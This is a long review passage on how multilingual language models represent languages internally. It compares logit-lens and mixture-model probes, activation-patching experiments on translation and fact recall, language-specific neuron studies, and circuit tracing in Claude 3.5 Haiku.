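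Bayazit and colleagues order the models by accuracy on INCLUDE because developers don't publish the full language breakdown of their training data. This ranking reflects general ability as well as multilingual training. Llama-3.1 ranks above Aya-23, though Takase and Honda estimate that Llama-3.1's training text was overwhelmingly English. Given that training data, its strong English signal under the logit lens is unsurprising despite its rank.

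### During training and after instruction tuning

Of the model families compared, only OLMo-2 and Apertus have public checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Bayazit and colleagues compared ten from each family, saved between about 210 billion and 4 trillion training tokens, on text in 21 languages. The probes' results follow the course of training, which they should not do if they reflected only quirks of the probes.

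In OLMo-2, which learned from mostly English text, the mixture model separated the languages confidently at the earliest checkpoint, and confident pivots were rare. Under the logit lens, dominance took the first 20 to 30% of the period to settle, and confident pivots were moderately common and slowly increased. The researchers interpret these results to mean that the model's hidden states keep languages apart early on, while the path to the output retains an English bias.

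Apertus changed abruptly between roughly 20% and 40% of the period, when both probes became much more confident about the late layers. Dominance, the average share a probe gives its top language, reached about 0.9. The probes still agreed little in both models, and least in Apertus, so they must often have been confident about different languages in that model. Averages can hide this, because two probes can give English the same small average share over a set of prompts and still disagree on each prompt.

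Most of the change during training occurred in the last quarter of the layers, so it matters less for claims about a pivot in the middle of the model.

Instruction tuning, the later training on requests and answers, did not consistently shift models towards English in a comparison that included base and tuned versions of Apertus, Llama-3.1 and EuroLLM. The differences between base and tuned versions were modest, and much smaller than those between checkpoints. A shift towards English had seemed likely because instruction-tuning data is often less multilingual than pretraining text.

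Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, used a mixture model to measure the share of tokens whose representations fit another language's cluster better than their own language's. Instruction tuning raised this share from 0.21 to 0.84 in the 560-million-parameter BLOOM. The shift was modest in the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM and in Qwen3-8B, consistent with what Bayazit and colleagues found at similar sizes.

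### Words split into several tokens

A probe that checks the vocabulary for a particular word is less reliable when that word has no token of its own. Most of the German and Russian words that Wendler and colleagues used have no such token, which can distort the comparison with English in either direction.

A word split into several tokens can score too high because the probability of its first token includes the probability of other words that begin with it. A split word can also score too low in the middle layers. The token "flower" has its own vector, which a hidden state for the concept can point towards. A Russian word split into four tokens has no vector of its own, and it shares the vector of its first token with every other word that begins with that token. English could then score highest simply because it has a single token for the concept.

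The Chinese results limit how much this can explain. The Chinese words are all single tokens, so English has no such advantage over Chinese. Yet in Llama-2, English still came first in both translation and the gap-filling task.

Zhong and colleagues remove the first distortion by multiplying the probabilities of all the pieces. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) uses the same method, on the grounds that the logit lens is designed for one next token. The second distortion remains, because the first piece still has to be decodable from the hidden state and a low probability there lowers the whole product.

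Results also depend on how a probe counts words in each language. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages and applies a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches, so a language with a weak signal may not register. Bayazit and colleagues kept words that begin with the same token as their English counterparts, which Wendler and colleagues excluded. Keeping them makes the test vocabulary more natural, but one token can then count for both English and French, so some of the English measured in French or Spanish may come from shared tokens.

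Languages that share a script raise a similar problem. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the first token of the reasoning text in Qwen-3, Swallow and CAT-Thinking. Because Japanese and Chinese share many characters, the study's automatic count could only separate English from non-English tokens. The researchers also inspected the tokens by hand and found a difference that this count would have missed. CAT-Thinking's tokens seemed mostly Japanese from the early layers, while many of those from Qwen-3 and Swallow were Chinese.

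Word length matters less if a probe counts whole groups of tokens. For each layer, *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) adds up the probability of all tokens in a given script, and separately that of English function words, such as "the". With Norwegian Nynorsk as the target, English function words had 1% of the probability at layer 16, peaked at 47% at layer 22 and fell to 3% by layer 33. With Russian as the target, Cyrillic tokens stayed at 5 to 10% until layer 23, then rose to 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33.

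Function words are not the English translation of any particular answer, so this looks like a general bias towards English, stronger than a concept space close to English nouns would produce on its own. Part of this bias may arise because the test pairs start from English. The change appeared at about the same layers whether it was measured by replacing hidden states or with the lens.

### What the mixture model discards

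The mixture model can also miss differences between languages, because one step keeps only enough directions to explain 98% of the variance. Suppose one direction accounts for 97% of the variance among hidden states, a second for 2%, and thousands of others share the last 1%. That step keeps the first two and drops the rest. If the languages differ only in the dropped directions, they look mixed.

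Holmström and colleagues found this in practice in 21 base models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. In every model where the mixture model indicated strong mixing, the rule had left only two dimensions at the layer where mixing peaked, whether the full hidden state had 1,024 dimensions or 5,120. Lowering the threshold to 90% did not change the split between models. They then trained a simple classifier to identify which of ten languages the model was reading. It did no better than chance on the retained directions but was right 96 to 99% of the time on the discarded ones.

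This weakens the conclusion that Shani and Basirat drew for BLOOM, since BLOOM models of at least a billion parameters are among those affected. Where the language information has been lost, a mixture model can't detect a dominant language even if one exists.

Bayazit and colleagues use the same 98% rule on different models. The dips in dominance in Llama-2 and Aya-23 could come from languages mixing or from the rule, and counting the retained directions layer by layer would help show which. In OLMo-2, the rule could instead raise dominance. It retained 3,477 directions in OPT, another model trained mostly on English, and if OLMo-2 is similar, its high dominance may come partly from multiplying many small differences. These doubts don't apply to the logit lens, so they weaken the case that the lens overstates English, but they don't show that the lens is accurate.

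Holmström and colleagues recommend a measure that uses all the dimensions of the hidden states. It finds the five nearest neighbours of each token's hidden state and counts how often they come from other languages. Across the 21 models, it correlated at 0.90 with how well a model trained on a task in English then did the task in other languages, compared with 0.52 for the mixture-model score. It seems the better measure of sharing, but it can't show whether the shared space is closer to English, because it counts neighbours from all other languages equally.

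### What remains undecided

Bayazit and colleagues say they can't determine which probe, if any, best reflects the model's internal computation, because nobody can observe the latent language directly. They tested one probe based on the geometry of hidden states and did not intervene on the models. They also leave open whether the disagreement holds at other model sizes, in languages with very little training data, or for code and mathematics, and whether it predicts failures in use.

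An intervention can at least show whether what a lens decodes has an effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this with a new lens, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the hidden state changes the model's final hidden states at the same position and all later ones, then averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The resulting matrix takes the place of Aⱼ in the tuned lens. It is computed from the model's responses to changes, so no training pushes it towards the final answer. Like the logit lens, the basic Jacobian lens handles only words that are single tokens.

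In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). Partway through the model, the lens returned "big" and "bigger" in English alongside the Chinese answer, 大. When the researchers replaced the components for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long"). The English words, or at least the directions they lay along, therefore helped produce the Chinese answer. This result comes from a single prompt, and the model is of a different kind from those in the probe comparison.

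Their second test, on eight passages, gives a reason for caution when inferring language from tokens. While the model worked on a Spanish text, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. Replacing it with "French" made the model identify the passage as French and name Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

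## Swapping meaning and language by activation patching

Activation patching intervenes on whole hidden states. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from the first run (the source) into the second (the target), and lets the second run continue from there:

h(i, j) in the target run ← h(i′, j) in the source run

Here j is the layer, and i and i′ are token positions in the two prompts. If the answer changes, the later layers must have used something in the copied vector, and the new answer suggests what it was.

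In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied the method to word translation in Llama-2-7B. The team includes all four researchers who had used the logit lens to find the English phase in Llama-2.

### One layer at a time

In their first experiment, the source prompt asks for a translation from German to Italian and the target prompt for one from French to Chinese. Each prompt begins with five solved examples. Suppose the source word means "book" and the target word means "lemon". Since the prompts differ in both concept and output language, the four relevant answers are "book" and "lemon" in Italian and in Chinese.

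Dumas and colleagues tested 200 such pairs, built from 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts. For each pair, they copied the hidden state one layer at a time at the last position, where the model is about to write its answer. They accepted every word that BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, gives for a concept, so "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" all count for "shop" in French. They otherwise scored answers as in the lens study.

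| Layer of the patch | Likeliest answer | Concept from | Language from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Target prompt | Target prompt |
| 12–16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) | Target prompt | Source prompt |
| 16–31 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) | Source prompt | Source prompt |

Patching the last position at layer 12 changes the output language from Chinese to Italian. That position doesn't yet encode the word to be translated, so the word still comes from the target prompt and the model outputs "limone". From about layer 16, the last position also encodes the concept, so the patch transfers both the language and the concept.

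The lens begins to return English words about halfway through Llama-2-7B, also around layer 16. By then the last position already holds the output language, so a delay in working out which language to answer in doesn't explain the English words.

Patching at layers 0 to 11 changes nothing, which could mean that the hidden state there is empty or that the two prompts share whatever it contains. Dumas and colleagues tested this with unsolvable source prompts, in which each line paired random words from random languages. Patching from these also did no harm up to layer 11, so the last position holds nothing about the particular translation in those layers. But it is not empty, because when the source was only a label and an opening quotation mark, with no examples before it, the right answer lost probability from layer 4 onwards. The researchers think that in these layers the quotation mark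 indicates where the translation goes.

### Separate or entangled

The first experiment did not produce "book" in Chinese at any layer. The last position encodes the output language before the concept and keeps encoding it, so a patch there can't transfer the concept alone. Dumas and colleagues instead patched the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced its hidden state at layer j and every later layer, because the last position seems to collect the concept over several layers, roughly 16 to 20. When the patch began at any layer from 0 to 15, the model gave the source concept in the target language with high probability. After that, the last position no longer takes information from the word.

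Two hypotheses fit the results so far. In the first, the hidden state for "Buch" contains a concept part that is the same in every language and a separate language part. The model then needs one mechanism per output language to turn the concept into a word. In the second, concept and language are inseparable, and the model represents "book-in-German" as a single unit. It then needs a mechanism for every pair of languages, such as one that turns German words into Chinese ones.

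Averaging can tell these apart. If a hidden state is a concept part z(C) plus a language part z(ℓ), the average over k input languages is

z(C) + (1/k) · Σ z(ℓ)

and the concept part comes through whole. With two-number vectors like those used earlier for "flower", concept first and language second, German "Buch" might be (3, 1) and Russian "книга" (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0). If each language had its own direction for the concept instead, "Buch" might be (3, 0) and "книга" (0, 3), and the average would be (1.5, 1.5). A mechanism that translates from German would find half of the signal it expects, mixed with Russian that it can't use. With five languages it would find a fifth.

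Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for a concept over source prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages, and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages. Patching this average into the French-to-Chinese prompt made the correct Chinese word more probable than patching from the single German-to-Italian prompt did, whereas the second hypothesis predicts a fall. As a control, they averaged over five sets of German-to-Italian examples, which gave no increase, so the benefit comes from the variety of languages. They compare the effect to a majority vote, in which the other languages correct one that maps a word badly.

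The increase is less impressive because Chinese, the language of the answer, is also one of the five input languages. A fifth of the average therefore comes from a prompt that contains the Chinese word itself, whereas the prompt in the single-prompt patch did not contain it.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) removed this overlap in *When Meanings Meet*. Using EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for European languages, they built their averages only from languages other than English and the two in the target prompt. For French to English, this left 42 ordered language pairs. They used 398 nouns, compared with about 100 concepts in earlier patching studies, and checked the whole word the model wrote, not only its first token. For most target languages and at most stages of training, the patched model did as well as or better than the same model translating the word normally, so the separate-concept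 account still holds under this stricter test.

They also had native speakers label the errors in the outputs, and found that some of the improvement comes from resolving ambiguous source words rather than from better translation. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without the patch, the model may write "avocado" where the dataset expects "attorney". With it, the model writes "attorney", because the other languages have different words for the two meanings and only one meaning survives the averaging. Similarly, the unpatched model copied French "tour" into English unchanged, while the patched model wrote "tower". Neither case supports the entangled account, since the averaged vector must still represent "lawyer" when the model is writing English. But such cases make the improvement a poor measure of how clean the shared concept is.

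Patching seems to work less well for rare words. When the input was French or Spanish, it produced more wrong answers than normal translation for the least frequent concepts. The wrong answers were often related to the right ones, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "arrow" for "archer", so the average can capture roughly the right meaning without the exact word.

### Writing definitions

Translating one word uses little of what a concept might contain, so Dumas and colleagues tested whether a model could also define a concept from averaged hidden states. The target prompt lists words with short definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and ends with a new word. They replaced that word's hidden states with averages for a different concept and let the model write the definition.

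They scored each definition by comparing it with BabelNet's definitions of the concept, using a sentence-embedding model, which gives texts of similar meaning similar vectors. They also scored three other texts: the definition Llama-2-7B wrote when given only the word, the one it wrote when the prompt contained the word in another language, and the bare word repeated. Definitions from patched concepts matched or beat those from direct prompting, and averaging over languages did slightly better than using a word from one language. Averages from translation prompts and from other definition prompts gave similar results, so the model seems to form similar representations for both tasks.

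The score measures closeness in meaning, so it would not detect a clumsy or slightly wrong definition. The concepts were also easy, taken from a list of 200 things that can be drawn. Dumas and colleagues give German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, as an example of the kind of word they did not test. A concept that only one language has a word for would be a harder test of a shared representation.

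### Which models received which tests

Dumas and colleagues say their observations generalize to six more models, including Aya 23 8B and Gemma 2 2B, though their experiments on those two are narrower than those on the others.

| Model | Language before concept (one-layer patches) | Averaged concept improves translation | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Clear, layers 12–16 | Yes | As good as prompting or better |
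| Llama 2 70B | Tested | Yes | Not reported |
| Llama 3 8B | Weaker | Yes | Not reported |
| Mistral 7B | Weaker | Yes | Not reported |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | Weaker | Yes | Not reported |
| Aya 23 8B | Not reported | Yes | Same trend |
| Gemma 2 2B | Not reported | Not reported | Same trend |

"Weaker" means that the probability of the target concept in the source language ("limone" in the example) peaks lower than in Llama 2 7B. Dumas and colleagues take this as a hint that these three models compute language and concept in overlapping layers.

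The paper lists Gemma 2 in its contributions but names it only in the definition test, not among the models for the translation experiments. For Gemma, the study therefore supports only the claim that the model can describe an averaged concept, not any claim about the order of language and concept. The result for Aya 23 is more informative because averaging helps even a model trained to be multilingual.

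### Recalling facts

For a while, the order found in translation seemed like it might be specific to that task. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) studied facts made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. They reported that the relation reaches the last position before the language does. Dumas and colleagues describe this as the opposite of their result.

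Fierro and colleagues used XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion), which continue text as Llama does, and mT5, which processes the input with one network and generates the answer with another. They kept only facts that a model completes correctly. In every experiment, they copied the hidden state at the last position of an English prompt into a second prompt, one layer at a time.

One experiment used pairs of prompts that ask for the same relation about different subjects, such as the capital of France in English and the capital of Germany in Russian. When a vector from the English prompt was copied into the Russian one at some layers, the model answered the Russian question in English, with "Berlin". The copied vector held the output language but not yet the answer. The model rarely gave the reverse result, Paris in Russian, with a rate of 6.9% or less for every language in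 EuroLLM.

In another experiment, the subject is the same and the relation differs. The English prompt asks for the capital of France, the Russian one for its official language. Now the patched prompt often answered with Paris, written in Russian. Here the copied vector held the relation but no output language. These are the rates in EuroLLM:

| Language of the patched prompt | Own answer, in English | English prompt's answer, in own language |
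|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 34.2% | 41.7% |
| Vietnamese | 16.1% | 3.9% |
| Turkish | 25.4% | 56.9% |
| Russian | 63.5% | 61.7% |
| Ukrainian | 62.5% | 66.0% |
| Korean | 75.7% | 71.4% |
| Arabic | 65.7% | 52.8% |

In the first of these experiments (middle column), the language appears at earlier layers than the answer, and in the second (right-hand column), the relation appears at earlier layers than the language. The evidence for Vietnamese is weak, with only about 100 pairs in the second experiment. XGLM gave broadly similar results. In mT5, the relation and the language appeared at about the same layers, perhaps because its decoder receives the same final encoder output at every layer and so does not need to process the input in stages.

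In XGLM and EuroLLM, the relation comes first, then the language, then the answer. In the translation experiment, the language comes before the concept. These orders are compatible because the relation in a factual question corresponds to the task in a translation prompt ("translate this word"), while the concept to be translated is closer to the answer. Dumas and colleagues used the same task in both prompts, so their patches couldn't show when the task information arrives.

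Fierro and colleagues similarly interpret the hidden state at the last position as a function vector, which makes the model carry out a particular task on whatever the prompt contains. When the model recalls a fact, the function is something like "name the capital, in English", and when it translates, the function is "translate into Italian". The model first builds up the function, then applies it to the subject of the fact or the word being translated.

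### What a patch can show about English

The averaging test contains no English, so no English word in the prompts can account for the result. This strengthens the evidence that the concept is shared, but it also means that the test doesn't measure how close the shared concept is to English.

The two hypotheses leave out the translation account of the English phase. If Llama-2 first turned "Buch", "книга" and the other words into the vector for English "book", the average would be a mean of near-copies of that vector and would lose nothing. The majority vote would work just as well, because the other languages would correct one language's mistranslation into English. The later layers would then turn "book" into Chinese, and the test would give the same result. The test therefore rules out concepts tied to their input language, but not concepts that are tied to English, neutral, or leaning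 slightly towards English.

Comparing patches from English with patches from other languages tests more directly whether the shared concept lies close to English. Körner and colleagues made this comparison by patching from prompts in which the model only has to copy an English word, as well as from the non-English averages. If the concept lay close to English, the English patch should work better.

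When EuroLLM-1.7B had to answer in English, the English patch was the best early in training, but the non-English average was close. When it had to answer in Chinese or Russian, the English patch was equal to or worse than the non-English average. This is evidence against a strong English bias in EuroLLM, even though half of its text in the first 90% of training was English. The two patches also differed little in Apertus-8B. In OLMo-2-7B, which was trained mostly on English, the English patch was generally stronger, especially early in training.

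The comparison has two weaknesses, which could bias it in opposite directions. The non-English patch averages many prompts while the English one comes from a single type of prompt, so the majority vote in the average could hide an advantage for English. For Apertus and OLMo-2, Körner and colleagues tested only answers in English. A vector from a prompt that copies "mill" may help the model write "mill" because it still holds the word's spelling, in which case the advantage in OLMo-2 would not show that the concept is English.

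*Language Defaults Before Content* uses a different kind of patch to look for English. It takes sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese, and copies the hidden state at the last position from the successful run into the failing one. To see what the copied vector contributes, it also tests three substitutes that contain no information specific to the sentence: a vector from another sentence, the average vector over all successful runs, and the average difference between successful and failing runs, which is added to the existing state.

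In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, all four vectors switched the output to English equally well at layers 15 to 16. Between 68% and 94% of the outputs were in English, depending on the pair of directions. At layer 17, the vector from the right sentence began to do better than the others. The same happened on multiple-choice reading questions, where accuracy with the right vector rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with a vector from another question stayed near the 25% expected from random guessing.

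| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output switches to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content of the sentence takes effect | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The switch to English would prove little on its own, because the successful prompts ended with the label "English:". The copied vector may simply carry an instruction to write English, as the vector in Dumas and colleagues' experiment carried an instruction to write Italian. The timing is stronger evidence, because in Gemma an instruction to write most other languages took effect later than the switch to English, only at layers 22 to 24, and more weakly. It moved 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian.

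The researchers conclude that the middle layers default to English and other well-resourced languages in the Latin alphabet. Their figures are also consistent with Italian taking effect early, which may be why language changed before concept in Llama-2. A patch in the other direction, from an Italian answer to a Chinese one, might have shown a later change. They also warn that they replaced only one vector at one position, so a patch that fails to turn Nynorsk into Swedish doesn't show that the output language is still undetermined. The language may already be encoded at other positions, such as the language labels in the examples.

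Two other studies can't settle the matter because all their patching involves English. *Translation Heads* (2026) separates the language of the output from the act of translating, using a corrupted prompt for each, but it tests Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 only on translation into or out of English. Fierro and colleagues took all their source vectors from English prompts, where an intermediate step through English can't be distinguished from a direct answer.

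This leaves room for the proposal in *Paths Not Taken* (2025), which assumes that models recall facts through an English-centred mechanism and convert the answer to the output language in the late layers. The paper's dataset for studying this contains 2,862 facts in six languages. Fierro and colleagues' results constrain the proposal, however. If EuroLLM found the answer first and chose the language afterwards, a patch between the two steps should have produced the English prompt's answer in the other language, such as Paris in Russian, but it seldom did. So the language instruction seems to be in place before the answer. But a model that already has an instruction to write Russian could still pass through the English name before producing the Russian one.

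Testing the English part of a hidden state requires changing that part and leaving the rest alone. The experiment that replaced "big" with "long" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to this than any whole-vector patch, because it changed only the components that a lens links to particular English words.

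## Neurons and circuits that serve one language or many

The patching experiments show at which layer a model holds a concept or an output language. But a patch replaces a whole hidden state, so it can't show which parts of the network produced that state. In each transformer layer, attention brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The feed-forward networks contain about 352,000 neurons in Llama-2-7B and 2.29 million in the 70B version. Each neuron multiplies the hidden state by its own weights, passes the result through a fixed function, and adds its own vector to the hidden state in proportion to the output. A neuron that is active almost only on French text may help convert French into the representation that languages share in the middle layers, or convert that representation back into French.

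### Finding neurons for one language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model and recorded how often each neuron's output was above zero. If p(ℓ) is the share of tokens in language ℓ on which a neuron is active, its score is

LAPE = −Σ s(ℓ) log s(ℓ), where s(ℓ) = p(ℓ) / Σₘ p(m)

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is low when a neuron is active mainly on one or two languages. A hypothetical neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and 3% of the tokens in each of six other languages would have an entropy of about 1.4 bits, compared with 2.8 bits for a neuron that is equally active on all seven.

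Tang and colleagues kept only neurons that scored in the lowest 1% and were active often enough in at least one language (the threshold was 51.5% of tokens in the 70B model). Without this threshold, they would have kept a neuron active on one French token in a thousand and on nothing else, because it would get the lowest possible score.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as "language-specific" if its score is low enough. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) adds that the results depend heavily on the cut-offs.

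### What switching them off does

Tang and colleagues set the outputs of one language's neurons to zero and measured how well the model still predicted Wikipedia text. In Llama-2, the damage fell mainly on the language whose neurons they had switched off. They saw similar patterns in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2. They also had Llama-2-70B answer open-ended questions, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10:

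| Neurons switched off | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers | Japanese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Performance in each language drops most when its own neurons are switched off, but the neurons are not cleanly separated by language. Switching off the Spanish neurons hurts performance in French almost as much as switching off the French ones. Chinese and Japanese share about a quarter of their neurons, probably because they share characters. Without its Chinese neurons, the model answered a simplified Chinese question about climbing Everest in a mixture of traditional characters and English sentences.

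Llama-2-70B has only 836 English-specific neurons, but between 4,980 and 6,154 for each of the other six languages. Tang and colleagues suggest that the dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. The definition also lowers the count, because a neuron active on both English and French text doesn't count as English. If other languages use mechanisms that the model learned from English, few neurons will be active on English alone. In BLOOM-7.1B, whose training text was about a third English, English again has the fewest (445), but Vietnamese has nearly as few (551).

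### Early layers, late layers or both

In Llama-2-70B, most language-specific neurons are near the two ends of the model. The second layer has about 7,000 and each of the last four has more than 1,000, while layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each. Tang and colleagues also measured the similarity between the hidden states of a text and its translation, and found that it is highest where these neurons are fewest. They conclude that the early neurons bring each language into a shared space and the late ones turn the result into words. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, also found neurons for six languages mainly in the first and last few layers, with less than 5% overlap between languages.

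BLOOM was already an exception in Tang and colleagues' paper. The appendix lists no language-specific neurons in the first four of the model's 30 layers and only a handful per layer up to layer 20. Nearly all of them are in the last few layers. So a multilingual model doesn't need the early cluster, or at least LAPE doesn't always detect it.

Studies of newer models disagree about the early cluster. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) used LAPE on Llama-3.1, Mistral Nemo and Aya-Expanse and found language-specific neurons mainly in later layers (17 to 28 in Llama-3.1). *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) again reports clusters in both early and late layers, in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B. Both papers may be describing the same distribution, with a small early cluster and a larger late one. In the 2026 study, LAPE identified just 146 neurons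 in the first four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Tang and colleagues found 274 for Vietnamese alone in the first layer of Llama-2-7B. The comparison is rough because the sets of languages differ, but the early cluster seems smaller in the newer model.

Which neurons are identified as language-specific depends on the method as well as the model. The 2026 study introduces a selection method that picks 91 neurons in the fourth layer of Llama-3.1-8B. LAPE picks 90 there, and only 34 neurons are in both sets. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) looked for neurons that track phrases and sentences in only Chinese or only English. These cluster towards the final layers in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4, but Gemma also has them in its first layers, and Gemma 2 in its early layers. Yet when *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) amplified LAPE neurons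 in Gemma 2 2B one layer at a time, the effect was strongest at layer 19 of 26 and weakest at layer 10. The layers where neurons respond to a language are not necessarily those where changing them affects the output most.

### The three-stage workflow

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, decoded every layer of two models on non-English prompts and used a language classifier to label each decoded token. In the middle layers, the tokens were mostly English. They propose that a model first understands the prompt by converting it into English, then solves the task in English, and finally answers in the language of the prompt. They suggest that in the middle stage, attention does the reasoning in English while the feed-forward networks supply knowledge stored in several languages.

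To test this, they defined neurons more broadly, as single rows or columns of the weight matrices in both attention and the feed-forward networks. A neuron's importance for a document is the size of the change in the hidden state after its layer when the neuron is removed:

importance = ‖h(j) without the neuron − h(j)‖

Zhao and colleagues assign a neuron to a language if its importance exceeds a threshold on every document in that language. Unlike LAPE, the method Tang and colleagues used, this rule doesn't require the neuron to be unimportant for other languages. This difference probably explains why Zhao and colleagues conclude that English has the most language-specific neurons, while Tang and colleagues found that it has the fewest.

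The experiments used Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama 2, and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Llama 2's chat version was unsuitable because it answered in English whatever the language of the question. Switching off about 0.13% of the neurons destroyed the models' ability to summarise news in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The average score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, fell from 26.6 to 0.37 in Vicuna and from 25.8 to 0.21 in Mistral. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons made no difference.

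To test the stages, they switched off each language's neurons in some layers only, then compared scores in that language and in English. The first stage covers 8 of the 32 layers in Vicuna and 6 in Mistral, and the last stage covers 2 and 3. The table gives scores before and after, with the other languages averaged:

| Task | Neurons switched off | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, others | Mistral, English | Mistral, others |
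|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | First stage | 57.5 → 56.5 | 53.9 → 46.0 | 57.1 → 56.2 | 55.6 → 48.3 |
| Reading comprehension | Middle stage | 57.5 → 40.9 | 53.9 → 38.6 | 57.1 → 53.2 | 55.6 → 47.0 |
| School mathematics | All except middle attention | 20.4 → 19.0 | 13.1 → 7.8 | 46.0 → 46.2 | 26.3 → 18.3 |
| Common-sense questions | Middle feed-forward networks | 57.8 → 57.5 | 39.5 → 37.5 | 61.7 → 61.2 | 37.5 → 35.1 |
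| Summaries | Last stage | 13.1 → 13.1 | 26.6 → 25.7 | 13.5 → 13.8 | 25.8 → 24.3 |

The most convincing result is for the first stage, where neurons matter for reading other languages but hardly matter for reading English. Zhao and colleagues chose the boundaries between stages that hurt Chinese reading comprehension most and English least, so the Chinese result in this row was bound to show a large drop. But German, which played no part in the choice, lost almost as much as Chinese in Vicuna, while Spanish lost less.

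The evidence that the middle layers rely on English is much weaker. Zhao and colleagues argue that they do because switching off neurons there lowers scores in every language. A language-neutral space would give the same result, since damaging shared neurons would affect every language that uses them. Switching off the neurons identified as Spanish in Vicuna's middle layers cut its English score from 57.5 to 29.5. This suggests sharing more than reliance on English, since these neurons aren't specific to Spanish in any ordinary sense. The claim that the model reasons in English therefore still rests on decoding the middle layers into words, which has the problems of any such lens.

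The evidence for a division of labour between attention and the feed-forward networks comes from small drops of 2 to 2.4 points. Removing the last stage's neurons also has a small effect, lowering the score on summaries by about a point, while removing a language's neurons from the whole model brings the score close to zero. Either most of what the model needs to write a Chinese summary lies before the last two or three layers, or the last layers can work without these neurons.

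Zhao and colleagues also used the neurons to improve Mistral in individual languages, training only a language's own neurons on 400 documents in that language. Average scores over the four tasks rose from 32.7 to 34.9 for Vietnamese and from 25.6 to 28.5 for Thai, with smaller gains for Arabic and Swahili. Training random neurons didn't help. The training text contained no English, but English scores rose by 3.5 points, more than those of any of the four target languages. This fits better with neurons that several languages use than with the researchers' interpretation that each language has its own set of parameters.

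### The circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often has several unrelated functions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced its feed-forward networks with a trained substitute made of 30 million features, units that are rarely active and often correspond to something a person can name, such as "opposites". They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer, and tested the resulting diagrams by changing the features in the original model.

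Researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found much the same circuit each time. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites together activate features for largeness. Other features, which respond to the opening quotation mark or the start of a document in a given language, track which language to answer in. These and the largeness features both feed into features that produce "large" in a particular language. Of the 27 features that the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts.

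Lindsey and colleagues changed the operation, the word and the language separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot", again in each prompt's language. Replacing the language features, which lie in the first few layers at the last token, changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. This position agrees with the patching results, in which the last token of a translation prompt represented the output language before it represented the concept. However, the synonym features had to be much stronger than normal to change the operation. The researchers set them to six times their normal strength, though the change began to work at about four times in all three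 languages.

To test whether languages share features beyond a single word, the researchers compared paragraphs on many topics with their French and Chinese translations and measured the proportion of active features each pair had in common. Translations shared many more features than unrelated paragraphs in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were highly language-specific. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared a larger proportion of its features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Its layers follow the same pattern found with LAPE in Llama-2-70B, even though the researchers didn't select features for responding to a single language.

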